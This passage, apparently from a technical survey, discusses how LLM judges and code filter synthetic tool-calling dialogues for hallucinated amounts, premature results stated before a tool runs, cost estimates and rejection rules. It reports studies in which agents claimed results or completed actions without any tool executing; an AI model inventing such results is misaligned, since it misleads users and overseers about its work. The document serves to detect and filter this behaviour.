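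The judge must check the tool responses, the user's messages, the agent's instructions and the system information before deciding that a statement has no source. It must accept a total calculated from figures the tools returned, a time rewritten from 16:40 to 4:40 PM, and the current date when the agent's system supplied it. It must also accept cautious common sense, such as "you may want to verify at the counter".

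These exceptions should prevent many false alarms, but some cases remain unclear. Under the prompt, invented timelines are faults, but typical lead times are acceptable general knowledge. "Within three days" could be either. A firm promise about one customer's money seems closer to an invented timeline, and a prompt for refund data could include this as a rule.

Some exceptions also suit voice agents better than typed dialogues. If a lookup fails, the agent may try variants of a confirmation code by swapping letters that callers often confuse, such as "b" and "d". This is sensible when the agent may have misheard the caller, but in typed training data the same exception would let through dialogues in which the assistant guesses identifiers.

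The four prompts differ in several ways that affect how easily a developer could reuse them:

| Prompt | Original purpose | Text under judgment | Accepted sources for a reply | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Filtering | Whole dialogue | No direct rule | Three digits |
| TEA-Bench | Evaluation | Latest assistant message | User messages, tool responses | Verdict and main fault |
| ToolFailBench | Evaluation | Answer to a single question | Tool response | Label, scores and reasoning |
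| EVA-Bench | Evaluation | Whole dialogue | Instructions, user messages, tool responses, system information, general knowledge | Evidence, flag and severity for each fault type |

An evaluation prompt can later become part of a filter. Sui and colleagues used their judge to help select 365 dialogues for training, keeping those with high quality scores and no detected hallucination, and then had people filter them further. An evaluation can compare agents fairly even if its judge makes some mistakes, as long as they affect every agent about equally, but a filter has to get individual dialogues right because each one it keeps becomes training data.

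### Checking one claim at a time

A judge can also give a separate verdict on each claim. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in conversations, a language model first extracts "atomic" claims, which are statements small enough to check separately. The system then searches the web for evidence, and a judge decides whether each claim is a hallucination.

A filter for synthetic dialogues can keep the extraction and the verdicts, but it should look for evidence in the transcript instead of on the web. The judge would write down each claim, any passage that supports it and a verdict. The table applies this method to the original refund dialogue, next to the likely result under GEM's criteria.

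| Claim | GEM's criteria | Source in the dialogue | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer will receive $84.50 | Probably miss it | None | Unsupported |
| The money will arrive within three days | Probably miss it | None | Unsupported |
| The email address in the tool call | Tool-call criterion catches it | None | Invented argument |
| The items total $79.20 | Accept it | Tool response: $31.50 + $47.70 | Supported |
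| The refund is complete | Context criterion probably catches it | Tool response: "pending" | Contradicted |
| The account has a store credit | Probably miss it | None | Unsupported |

The advantage comes mostly from making the judge name a source. It must either find a passage about a store credit or leave the source column empty, whereas a judge that gives one verdict on the whole dialogue might pass over the credit because it sounds plausible. Only text from before the claim should count, because otherwise the later tool response could appear to support an earlier promise.

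Separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones also helps. The tool response contradicts "complete" and shows how to correct it, but nothing supports the store credit, so the only safe repair is to delete it.

This method depends on the extraction step. If the extractor turns "your $79.20 refund is complete and I've added a store credit" into a single claim about the refund, the judge never considers the credit. *HalluHard* defines its hallucination rate as

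$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

and a claim that the extractor misses is absent from both parts of the fraction. A low rate can therefore mean that the text was sound or that the extractor overlooked the inventions. A developer could test this by adding known false claims to some dialogues and checking how many reach the judge.

Claim-by-claim checking also takes more work. *HalluHard* found about 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. Customer-service replies are usually shorter, but even at three claims per assistant message, an average GEM dialogue would need about 70 verdicts. A filter would not, however, need *HalluHard*'s web searches, which cost about $0.11 for those ten answers.

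*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, groups 27 types of hallucination into seven families and uses a separate judge prompt for each family. The judge answers yes or no to each item on a checklist and identifies the passage responsible for any fault. Each dialogue takes seven calls, regardless of how many claims it contains.

### Which numbers can a program check?

An invented amount can look as plausible as a correct one, so numbers deserve a separate check. In *FinToolSyn*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) built about 149,000 synthetic dialogues about finance. Their tests of models include a separate measure, Key Digit Accuracy, which allows no error in critical financial values. A program can do more or less of such a check depending on where the number came from.

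A copied number is the simplest case. The program removes currency signs and commas before comparing, so "$1,001" and "1001" count as the same value. It also needs to compare the number with the right field, not just find it somewhere in the tool response. If the assistant gives the second item's price, $47.70, as the price of the first, a plain search will still find the number. The program may need a language model to work out which field the assistant's sentence refers to.

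Calculated numbers require more care because code adds reliably but must be told which numbers to add. If it tried every combination of returned numbers, many invented totals would match one by chance, since twenty prices can form more than a million combinations and there are only 100,000 possible amounts in cents below $1,000. It would be safer for the judge to name the calculation, such as 31.50 + 47.70, and for code to work out the result. Bogavelli and colleagues leave the arithmetic to the judge, with instructions to verify it carefully and not to confuse a total with a difference.

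For rounded numbers, a program can check that the stated value is correct to the precision the assistant used. If the source gives *x* and the assistant states *v* to *d* decimal places, the test is

$$|x - v| \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

If the source value is $79.20, "about $79" passes because it is off by $0.20 and the limit is $0.50. "About $80" fails unless the developer allows rounding to the nearest ten. A tool call that pays the refund should still contain the exact amount.

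Unit conversions with fixed factors are also easy to check. Soni's rubric accepts "5h 47m" for 347 minutes, and code can confirm that the two are equal. A currency conversion, however, needs a source for the exchange rate. Dates may also need outside information. If the assistant works out when a three-month voucher expires, the judge can confirm the date only if it knows when the conversation took place.

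A program should call a number invented only after ruling out these possibilities, since a strict match will reject some sound answers. Soni compared rules written in code with the labels of two judges. Across 19 models, tool use was correct in an average of 71.05% of the tasks that required a tool according to the rules, and 75.02% according to a majority vote of the rules and both judges. The two judges together overruled the code on 8.4% of the 18,900 labels, or about 1,600.

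Soni attributes much of the difference to correct paraphrases that the rules did not recognise. That is plausible, but the comparison has no human labels to show which verdicts were right, and the two judges could make the same mistakes. The rules also had the advantage of being given the value that a correct answer to each task should contain. A program filtering synthetic dialogues would first have to find that value in the transcript.

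Code should handle exact identifiers, arithmetic and fixed conversions, while the judge should identify what a number refers to and which values it should come from.

### What does the judge need to see?

A judge can only compare a claim with the sources it has, so it should see everything the agent could legitimately have used. Bogavelli and colleagues give the judge the agent's instructions and role, the list of tools, the date and time, and the full conversation with every tool call and response. They also account for what the agent could not know. If an agent receives a transcript of a phone call that misspells the name "Kin" as "Kim", the judge must not blame it for using "Kim".

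A judge that isn't given the full context can flag supported claims or miss invented ones. If it can't see the assistant's instructions, it would mistake a genuine three-day refund policy for an invention. It also needs the list of tools to tell whether the assistant was able to issue a store credit.

GEM's capability criterion depends on the tool list, because the judge has to decide whether the available tools could meet the user's request. But the published prompt has only one input field, labelled as the trajectory. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues define the trajectory as the instructions and messages, and treat the tool list as a separate output. They do not say whether the judge received both.

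The prompt in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes the tool definitions and instructs the judge to rely on them instead of its own knowledge. This matters for made-up tools, because the judge might otherwise credit a simulated refund service with features that only a similar real one has.

A judge needs to see the tool responses to detect hallucinations. Sui and colleagues use one judge to score the quality of emotional support and another to detect hallucinations. The quality judge sees only what the user would see, so it can assess whether a reply is kind and helpful but can't tell a weather report that the agent looked up from one that it made up. The hallucination judge also sees the tool responses. Adding a question about accuracy to an existing quality judge is therefore not enough to turn it into a hallucination filter.

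More context makes the reading harder. When Bogavelli and colleagues validated their judges, expert linguists struggled to identify subtle faults in long conversations unless they could see the evidence the judges had picked out. Splitting the task by message or claim gives the judge less to assess at once while keeping all the sources visible.

### Does it help to ask for reasons?

Published prompts differ widely in what they ask the judge to report. GEM forbids any explanation. Sui and colleagues ask for a short description of the most obvious hallucination but no justification. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* asks for the exact faulty words, the earliest turn with a hallucination and a suggested correction, and it allows the judge to answer "uncertain". Bogavelli and colleagues require evidence for each type of fault.

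In that last prompt, the evidence comes before the verdict. Language models write their output in order, so the evidence can influence the verdict. If the verdict came first, any evidence that followed could only justify it.

There is no clean test of whether asking for evidence makes the judge more accurate. Soni comes closest, comparing the judge that followed the decision tree with one that had to identify specific evidence and cite at least some of it in its reasoning. The decision-tree judge was stricter, and judged tool use correct about six percentage points less often. But the two prompts ran on different models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, so the gap may have nothing to do with the request for evidence.

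The choice of model can easily produce a difference of that size. Bogavelli and colleagues tested three models as judges of faithfulness on the same 137 examples. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct rating for 83.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 81.0% and GPT-5.2 for 70.8%. These were the examples used to develop the prompt, and a person decided the correct rating only when the three models disagreed, so the models were graded partly against their own answers. Even so, the gap between them is large enough that a fair test of reasons would have to keep the model fixed.

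GEM bans explanations, but its judge may still reason before it answers. The judge, Qwen3-32B, has a mode for working through a problem before giving its final output, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether they used it.

The practical case for asking the judge for quotes is stronger. If the judge has to quote the faulty words, a program can confirm that the assistant wrote them. If the judge accepts a claim, it can quote the supporting passage, and the program can check that the passage exists. These checks would take almost no computation and would expose some of the judge's hallucinations. The quotes would also give human reviewers a place to start, unlike GEM's three digits.

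Quotations are less useful when the judge decides that a claim has no source, because there is nothing to quote. For an invented amount, a program can search the dialogue for the figure and for the values it might have been calculated from. For the store credit, a search for the word "credit" might miss a tool response that called it a "goodwill balance", so a second reader, human or model, would have to go through the transcript.

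## How can a filter catch results stated before the tool has run?

The assistant in the refund dialogue promised $84.50 before any tool had returned a price. To recognise this as a fault, a judge has to compare the promise with what the dialogue contained at that point and ignore what came later. For a claim in message *t*, the evidence that counts is

$$E_t = \{\, m_i : i < t,\ m_i \text{ is an instruction, a user message or a tool response} \,\}$$

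A premature result does not follow from $E_t$ and depends on a tool response that arrives later, if it arrives at all.

There is good reason to reject a result stated before the tool has run, even if the tool's later response matches it. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token from only the tokens before it. When the model learns to write "$84.50", those earlier tokens include a request and an order number but no price, so it learns to state an amount without looking it up.

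### Plans, expectations and outcomes

A filter can't simply ban everything the assistant writes before a tool call, because users expect to hear what is happening. It has to separate announcements from results. Suppose the assistant writes each of these before looking anything up:

| Message | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me look up that order." | Plan | Acceptable |
| "If the order qualifies, the money goes back to your card." | Conditional expectation | Acceptable if the instructions contain this rule |
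| "You should get about $84.50." | Hedged outcome | Fault, because the figure has no source |
| "I've found your order." | Asserted outcome | Fault |
| "You'll receive $84.50." | Asserted outcome | Fault |

A filter can test whether any response the tool could return would make the message false. "Let me look up that order" stays true even if the lookup fails. "I've found your order" is false if the number matches nothing, and "You'll receive $84.50" is false for almost every order in the shop. Tense is a poor guide, because the first of these two false claims is about the past and the second is about the future.

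Some messages remain borderline. "I'll get that refunded for you" contains no figure and sounds like a plan, but it promises a refund that the shop may refuse. A judge with a strict prompt would reject it and accept "I'll request the refund", while a judge with a lenient prompt would accept both as ordinary politeness.

A figure stated before a tool call can also be justified. If an earlier lookup had returned the two prices and the shop's instructions promised full refunds, the assistant could state $79.20 before calling the refund tool. It could also repeat an amount the user had asked for. A program that rejected every number stated before a call would throw away dialogues like these.

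### How the rest of the dialogue hides the fault

A judge that reads the whole transcript sees all the later tool responses. If one of them contains the promised amount, the promise looks supported. In the refund dialogue, the prices add up to $79.20, so the judge can at least notice a mismatch. If they had added up to $84.50, the assistant's opening promise would have looked accurate.

Such a match is quite likely when one generator writes both the assistant's turns and the tool's responses, because a language model writes each passage to fit the text before it. Once the assistant has stated a total of $84.50, the most natural tool response has prices that add up to that amount. A more consistent generator would produce such matches more often. A real database's prices are set before the conversation starts, so a guessed total would usually be wrong and visibly contradict the tool's response.

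Later text can also make a correct claim look wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly reports an order as "paid", and a refund then changes its status to "refunded". A judge that compares the assistant's statement with the final status may wrongly reject the dialogue.

### Judging each message on its prefix

The filter can cut the dialogue off after the message being judged, so the judge sees only the instructions, the tool list and the conversation up to that point. The judge then checks whether the last message states anything that the earlier text does not support. The filter repeats this for the next assistant message, cutting the dialogue off after that message instead.

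Several systems come close to this. The hallucination module in TEA-Bench, described in the previous section, reads only the conversation so far, but its purpose is to evaluate agents. *dlgforge*, a package that generates dialogues from a knowledge base, can run a judge on each turn during generation, when the later turns presumably don't exist yet. But each turn includes both a retrieval and an answer, so a judge run at the end of the turn would already have the retrieved text. Tian and colleagues mention another dataset, ToolMind, that filters each turn after generation to catch errors that spread, but they don't describe what text its judge is given.

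None of these descriptions presents the method as a way to catch premature results. There also seems to be no published comparison of whole-transcript and prefix judging on the same dialogues, so the case for the method rests on the reasoning above.

The main objection is that the judge has to read much more text. GEM's dialogues average 46 messages, about 23 of them from the assistant. If assistant messages alternate with the others, the judge reads prefixes of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 46 messages. That adds up to 552 messages, twelve times the length of the dialogue. Each prompt also has to include the criteria, instructions and tool list.

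The table gives rough costs for this, assuming 100 tokens per message and 2,000 tokens for the criteria, instructions and tools. It uses a price of $0.15 per million input tokens, which *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) lists for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The judge's output would add a little to the cost.

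| What the judge reads | Judge calls per dialogue | Tokens read per dialogue | Cost of 10,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dialogue once | 1 | 6,600 | $10 |
| The prefix of each assistant message | 23 | 101,200 | $152 |
| Only the prefixes of messages that call a tool | up to 16 | about 70,000 | about $106 |

Even the most expensive option costs about 1.5 cents per dialogue. That is roughly what Crouse and colleagues spent to generate each of their examples, so it would matter to a low-cost pipeline, but it is small next to the $0.49 that each SAP dialogue cost. Many model servers can also store their work on a prefix and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. Putting the criteria first, the dialogue next and the question last would avoid most of the repeated processing.

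The last row of the table works because a premature result comes before the tool response that would establish it. After the last tool response, a prefix judge and a whole-transcript judge have the same tool evidence. A program can find the messages that make tool calls, skip those with no prose, and send the rest to the judge. It should also send any message that promises a result but leaves the call for a later message.

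In another variant, the judge reads the dialogue only once. The developer numbers the messages and asks the judge to list each claim with the number of the message that supports it. A program then compares that number with the number of the message containing the claim. If the only support the judge finds comes after the claim, the program flags the claim as premature. This method uses the judge's access to later messages to catch the error, but it misses any claim the judge doesn't list.

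False alarms are a more serious cost than tokens. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound messages, and its errors are independent, then a filter that drops a dialogue for any flag will lose

$$1 - 0.99^{23} \approx 21\%$$

of sound dialogues. Checking only the messages before tool responses reduces this loss as well as the bill.

Prefix judging can't fully replace reading the whole dialogue. When the assistant writes "Let me look up that order", the prefix doesn't show whether a lookup follows. In the ToolFlow dialogue where the assistant said it was registering a field boundary but never called the tool, that message would pass a prefix check.

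### A call and an answer in one completion

Agents can also state results before a tool has run because of the software around them. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs contained an answer that reported a result although no tool had run. These figures are lower bounds because the detection rule misses some cases.

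The cause was mostly the software that ran the models. It prompted each model to write an action, wait for the result and then write a final answer. But it didn't stop the model after the action, and it accepted a final answer as soon as it found one. A model could therefore write "look up the weather in Mumbai" and the temperature in one uninterrupted stretch of output, and the run would end without the lookup.

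The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs with no executed tool call, and in 462 of these the model wrote an action and a final answer together. Some of the answers were refusals or unfilled placeholders, but one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled 272 of the 469 (58%) as reporting a result or a completed action. The experiment was meant to corrupt the first tool call in each run, but this could not have affected these answers because no call had been executed.

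Gurram suggests three fixes: stop the model's output after an action, reject a final answer that follows an unexecuted action, or use the model's native function-calling interface. The paper has some evidence for the third. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with the original software and in 93.5% with native function calling. Using real tools instead of simulated ones made little difference. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. That makes sense, because the model invents the answer before either kind of tool runs.

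These were test runs, not training data, but a generator that writes a call and an answer in one completion will have the same problem. A careless pipeline could conceal it by running the call afterwards and inserting the response between the call and the answer, which makes the finished dialogue appear to be in the right order. A prefix judge would then see the response before the answer and might accept a lucky guess. The safest approach is to discard everything the model writes after a call, run the tool, and ask for a new reply. Developers who collect existing dialogues need a log of which text came from which completion.

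People can miss these invented results too. Three annotators labelled 100 of Gurram's runs by comparing the answers with short descriptions of the tasks. In at least eight cases, the majority accepted a plausible result from an agent that had executed no tool. The descriptions didn't contain the correct values, so it was hard to fault a convincing answer without checking the execution record.

Gurram's detection rule flags an answer if it asserts a result or a completed action when no tool output exists. It doesn't flag plans or refusals. On 734 runs without a tool call, GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, agreed with 96.4% of the rule's flags, but the rule found only 66.3% of the answers that the judge considered fabricated. This comparison has no human labels yet, so the figures measure agreement between two automatic methods.

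The current version of the paper also withdraws several earlier claims, including that a lightweight runtime monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. The monitor had lowered the number of wrong answers mainly by making agents decline to answer more often. It also cannot detect an invented claim when no tool has run, because it compares the answer with tool output.

### What published prompts say about order

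DiGiT-TC, a pipeline by Crouse and colleagues at IBM, is one of the few with a filter rule about timing. Its judge reads the complete conversation and answers yes or no. Reasons to fail a conversation include invented or placeholder arguments and a user request that refers to "upcoming tool call outputs in past tense". This last rule applies to the user's messages and does not mention the assistant's.

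That choice follows from the order in which DiGiT-TC writes a dialogue. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, plans the tool calls, writes a user request to match them, simulates the tool responses, and only then writes the assistant's summary of the results. The assistant therefore has little opportunity to state a result early, but the user's request could do so because the model already has the planned calls in its prompt when it writes the request. In the paper's cinema example, the plan is to check a film's showtimes and book the first one. The model might carelessly write the request as "Book the first showtime you found", although nobody has searched yet.

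If the simulated user states a result before the tool has run, the assistant can repeat it and appear to have a source, because user messages count as evidence. For example, the user might write "Thanks for finding the $84.50" before any lookup. A filter that checks only the assistant's messages would miss the invented figure.

The generator's prompt tries to prevent the problem by requiring every user request to be entirely in the present tense. This rule is too broad, because it would forbid "I ordered a lamp last week and it arrived broken", which might begin a refund request. The filter's rule is better because it concerns only results that do not exist yet, but it relies on a judge that can see the whole conversation to work out which outputs were still to come.

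A developer could extend the rule to the assistant by failing any conversation in which a message states an outcome that only a later tool response could establish. Because this wording doesn't specify a tense, it would also catch "You'll receive $84.50". Crouse and colleagues do not report how often their rule fired or how often it was right, so the wording is an untested starting point.

DiGiT-TC also has a step similar to a prefix check on tool calls. A model receives the user's request, the tools and the earlier conversation, and writes the calls again. A program keeps the example only if the new calls include all the original input values. In principle, this tests whether someone without the original plan could reach the same calls, but the published prompt also lists values that the model must use, so the model can reproduce a value that was never in the request.

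SAP applies its safeguards during generation. On turns with tool calls, the assistant writes no prose, so it cannot make a premature promise. On turns without calls, the model that writes the reply receives the history of executed calls and must not claim an action "unless prior tool messages prove it". It also must not use general knowledge to answer a request for a tool action, or claim success when an earlier response contains an error or is empty.

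Another of SAP's rules addresses a risk created by its own pipeline, which is that the assistant may state a result before the tool has run. To make harder examples, SAP takes a finished dialogue, removes a value from the user's message and has the assistant ask for it. The user supplies the value in the next turn, and the assistant then makes the call. SAP already ran that call in the original dialogue, so the pipeline has the result before it writes the assistant's question. The prompt therefore tells the assistant to state what is missing "rather than pre-computing the answer".

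Keeping later results out of the writer's prompt probably protects better than the rule itself, because the writer cannot copy a result it never receives, though it can still guess one. SAP's final judge checks whether messages match the user's intent and whether the harder variants have the right structure. The paper does not list unsupported replies among the judge's criteria or report how often replies broke the rules.

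### Speaking while the tool runs

The problem is harder to avoid with voice agents. They usually say something during a lookup because silence sounds like a fault, so their training data needs messages that come before a result. Braun (2026), in *Voice-Light*, built 3,999 synthetic conversations for such an agent. Before each tool call, the assistant speaks a short "bridge", which might be "Let me check that for you".

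Qwen3.6-27B wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, but a separate program, the controller, determined the order:

1. The model writes a user message.
2. The model writes either a spoken reply or a bridge followed by a tool call.
3. If there is a call, the controller obtains the result and adds the call and the result to the conversation.
4. Only then does the controller ask the model for the next assistant message.

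The model cannot write a call, its result and the answer in one go, so the final answer always comes after a result. The controller also ensures that the model writes the bridge before seeing the result, but it does not stop the model from guessing the result there. For example, "You'll get $84.50 back within three days" is only seven words long and would fit where a bridge belongs.

Whether the record contradicts a wrong guess depends on the tool. The conversations use a calculator, a clock and a web search. Code produces the calculator and clock results, so a wrong guess about the time contradicts the clock's output. The same language model writes the search results, and if its prompt includes the bridge, it may write a result that agrees with the guess. For the calculator, a correct total may already follow from the numbers in the user's question. An assistant that states this total early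 has made the call unnecessary but hasn't invented anything.

Braun originally had the model judge the conversations too, but disabled this after a manual review found its false positives counterproductive. The paper gives neither the judge's criteria nor its error rates. Braun calls the rejection "subjective", so the judge may have assessed general quality rather than premature results. A judge could plausibly mistake bridges for unsupported claims, since they describe work that has not happened yet, but the paper doesn't confirm that this was the problem. Braun's experience with this one judge is weak evidence about prefix judging.

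The remaining checks were all structural. They covered call format, the order of calls and results, calculator and clock outputs, stray markup and the length of spoken messages, but did not test the claims in a bridge.

This gap matters because Braun's loss masking keeps the bridges in the training target. In cases that called for a bridge, Qwen3-1.7B produced one of 1 to 12 words 7.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 94.3% afterwards. The test measured the bridge's length but not whether it announced a result. Since the model learned to produce bridges so readily, it would probably also learn to state premature results if the data contained many of them.

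A filter could judge only the bridges, each with the conversation before it, and check whether the bridge states anything that depends on the tool's result. The corpus has 11,810 user messages, 15,308 assistant messages and 3,498 tool calls. The number of assistant messages is exactly the sum of the other two, which fits one ordinary reply per user message plus one bridge per tool call. Judging the 3,498 bridges would therefore take fewer judge calls than judging each of the 3,999 conversations once.

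A transcript of a live voice agent may not show whether the agent stated a result before the tool returned it. In its guidance on evaluating voice agents, OpenAI recommends following a request through to the tools actually executed, because these agents can delegate work while they continue to speak. In Braun's live system, the tool can run while the bridge is still playing. Some web searches took under half a second and others about two seconds, so a result could arrive before the user had heard the end of the bridge, even though the system had written the bridge without it. A filter for such data needs to know when the system generated each piece of text, because a guess can look like a report of the result if the filter goes by when the user heard it.

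## How does a judge's verdict become a decision to reject?

A judge might return a single digit, a set of scores or a list of faulty claims. Two developers with identical verdicts can still end up with very different training data, depending on their rejection rules. These are the main rules, which developers often combine:

```
ANY FAILURE
    if any criterion fails: drop
    else: keep

THRESHOLD
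    if mean(scores) < cutoff or min(scores) < floor: drop
    else: keep

TOP SHARE
    sort all dialogues by score, highest first
    keep the first K and drop the rest

AGREEMENT
    if fewer than M of N judges accept: drop
    else: keep

MASKING
    for each assistant message:
        if the judge rejects it: leave it out of the training loss
    keep the dialogue

REPAIR
    if the judge accepts: keep
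    else: rewrite the faulty part and judge again
        if the judge accepts: keep
        else: drop
```

### Cheap checks first

Most pipelines run ordinary code before they apply any of these rules. In GEM, Xu and colleagues combine format checks with a judge and keep only the dialogues that pass both. When each stage only keeps or drops dialogues, their order doesn't change the final data, but running the code first leaves fewer dialogues to judge.

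Filtering dialogues with code before judging them can save a lot of money. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, estimated that having GPT-4o judge all 258,134 dialogues in a public coding collection would cost about $18,600. Code first removed the runs that had failed their tests, those too long for training and a few other unsuitable ones, leaving 38,382 that would cost about $2,750 to judge.

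Checks written in code can also reject useful dialogues. *TOUCAN* (2025), a large dataset built with real tools, excludes any dialogue that contains no tool calls or has a failure in a tool response, and then uses language models to rate qualities such as completeness. Excluding every dialogue with a failed response is easy to automate, but it also removes those in which the assistant honestly reports the failure. These are useful examples because models often invent a value when a tool returns nothing usable.

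When the correct answer is known, a pipeline can start by asking a judge whether the final answer matches it. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) generates five attempts at each search task and has GPT-4o discard those whose final answer is wrong. GPT-5.4 then checks the tool use and reasoning in the rest. The second check is necessary because an agent can reach the right answer through an unsupported step.

### One failure or an average?

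*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses the any-failure rule. The project trains agents to delegate work to other agents and give those agents access only to the files and tools they need. Its judge checks whether each dialogue completes the task, stays within those permissions, follows the written skill it was based on, and reads naturally. Of 4,413 dialogues, 2,871 (65%) passed every criterion. The judge recorded 1,840 failures among the other 1,542, so some dialogues failed in more than one way.

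Under this rule, good marks on other criteria cannot make up for an invented fact. But the rule covers only what the criteria measure, and none of these four directly checks whether each claim has a source.

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score threshold. Its generator, Qwen3-32B, scores its own dialogues from 1 to 10 on six criteria. Three are whether the user's request suits the tools, is clear and sounds natural. The other three are whether the assistant succeeded, avoided unnecessary steps, and gave a final reply that the tool responses support (grounding). A dialogue with a single user request passes if its average is at least 8 and no score is below 4.

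A dialogue can therefore pass with a grounding score of 4. The scores below are made up to show how this works:

| Tool fit | Clarity | Naturalness | Success | Grounding | Efficiency | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 8.0 | Pass |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 7.8 | Fail |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8.8 | Fail, because of the floor |

The first row is a plausible result for the refund dialogue. The second dialogue invents nothing but fails because it is slightly clumsy. Losing *d* points on one of six criteria lowers the average by *d*/6, so even a grounding score of 1 would leave an average of 8.5 if the other five scores were perfect. Only the floor can catch such a dialogue, and 4 is a low floor for a criterion that is supposed to exclude hallucinated facts.

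For conversations with several user requests, Liang and colleagues add a score for how well later requests build on earlier results:

$$S = 0.4\,Q + 0.4\,T + 0.2\,A$$

*Q* is the average of the three request scores, *T* is the average of success, grounding and efficiency, and *A* is the added score. The total must reach 8, again with no score below 4. Grounding counts for about 13% of the total, down from about 17%.

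The grounding score can itself be an average over the dialogue's messages. A judge might reasonably give 9 out of 10 to a dialogue in which one of 23 assistant messages mentions an invented store credit, but the model would still train on that message. A developer can avoid both problems by using a separate pass-or-fail test for unsupported claims and averaging only the other qualities. StateGen's judge would allow something similar, because it scores hallucination separately.

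### Keeping the top share

Li and colleagues kept the 1,024 dialogues with the highest GPT-4o scores, about 2.7% of the 38,382 eligible. This rule is convenient for a developer with a fixed training budget, but it sets no absolute standard. It will keep some dialogues with invented facts if most of the pool contains them, and it will drop 97% of the pool even if every dialogue is sound.

Selecting such a small share also magnifies any quirk in the score. Li and colleagues built a second scorer from ordinary code, which ranks dialogues by patterns in the agent's actions. They left out one measure that had passed their numerical tests because, when they included it, 99.9% of the selected dialogues showed the same behaviour pattern.

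The code-based scorer can process the entire collection for 10 to 20 cents, but it can't replace a hallucination judge because it doesn't test whether claims are supported. A developer could first drop every dialogue with an unsupported claim and then keep the highest-scoring share of the rest. Taking the best 1,024 first and then removing the faulty ones would leave fewer than 1,024.

### Why long dialogues fail more often

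False alarms add up over a dialogue's tool calls just as they do over its messages in prefix judging, so the any-failure rule is harder on long dialogues. If a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of sound calls, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects a sound dialogue with *n* calls is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

At *f* = 1%, the filter would reject about 15% of sound dialogues with 16 calls, the average in GEM. The table gives the rate for other lengths and error rates:

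| Sound calls wrongly flagged | 6 calls | 16 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 15% | 33% |
| 2% | 11% | 28% | 55% |
| 5% | 26% | 56% | 87% |

Independence means that a wrong flag on one call doesn't change the chance of a wrong flag on another call in the same dialogue. Real errors probably cluster. For example, a judge that misreads one date format may flag every call that uses it. With 16 calls per dialogue and a 1% error rate per call, the share of sound dialogues wrongly rejected must lie between 1% and 16%. It would be 1% if the judge wrongly flagged either all 16 calls in a dialogue or none, and 16% if no dialogue ever had more than one wrong flag.

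Clustering therefore saves data overall but concentrates the losses in one kind of dialogue. The filter might reject only 3% of sound dialogues and still remove nearly all of those that involve dates.

The formula does not apply directly to a judge that gives one verdict on the whole dialogue, as GEM's does. A developer would have to measure such a judge's false rejection rate separately for short and long dialogues.

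### Asking several judges

A developer can reduce false alarms by taking a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each wrongly flag 1% of sound calls, and their errors are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only about 0.03%. The filter would then lose about 0.5% of sound 16-call dialogues, compared with 15% with one judge. But if all three judges had to accept every call, the loss would rise to about 38%. Requiring agreement can thus make a filter more lenient or stricter, depending on whether the judges must agree to reject or to keep.

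These figures overstate how well majority voting works, because language models often make the same mistakes. A majority vote also misses any fault that only one judge detects.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a majority vote to filter training data for models that detect unsafe text. Several language models label each example as safe or unsafe, and the pipeline excludes any example whose label lacks majority support. The same rule would work on a judge's verdicts about claims, although the data in the paper are not agent dialogues.

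Even capable judges can disagree about which dialogues to reject. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GLM-5.2 was the judge, and GPT-6 Sol judged a random sample of 100 dialogues using the same criteria. The two reached the same decision on 91% of them. If that rate held for all 4,413 dialogues, about 400 would be kept or rejected depending on which model was the judge. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right.

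Another option is to compare several attempts at a task. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) keeps an agent's work only if repeated attempts reach the same answer. This makes sense when every attempt analyses the same data, but it could reject sound dialogues when the tools are simulated, because a simulated tool might return different prices each time.

### Masking the faulty message

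Masking keeps the dialogue but does not train the model on the faulty message. Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*, do this for agents that search the web. They mask malformed tool calls and behavioural mistakes, such as compressing the agent's notes too early. Their training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i T_i}\sum_i M_i \sum_{j=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta(x_{i,j} \mid x_{<i},\, x_{i,<j})$$

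Here $x_{i,j}$ is token *j* of message *i*, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that message. $M_i$ is 1 for a sound assistant message and 0 for a faulty one. It is also 0 for messages the assistant did not write, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

With masking, false alarms discard much less data. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound messages, the developer loses only those messages instead of 15% or more of the dialogues.

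*ToolMind Technical Report* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) combines masking with a filter on whole dialogues. One judge scores each complete dialogue 0 or 1 for coherence, consistent roles, sound logic and correct tool use, and the pipeline drops dialogues that score 0. A second judging step then scores each response 0 or 1. This is a form of prefix judging, because the judge reads only the list of tools, the conversation so far and the response being scored. Neither prompt explicitly mentions invented facts.

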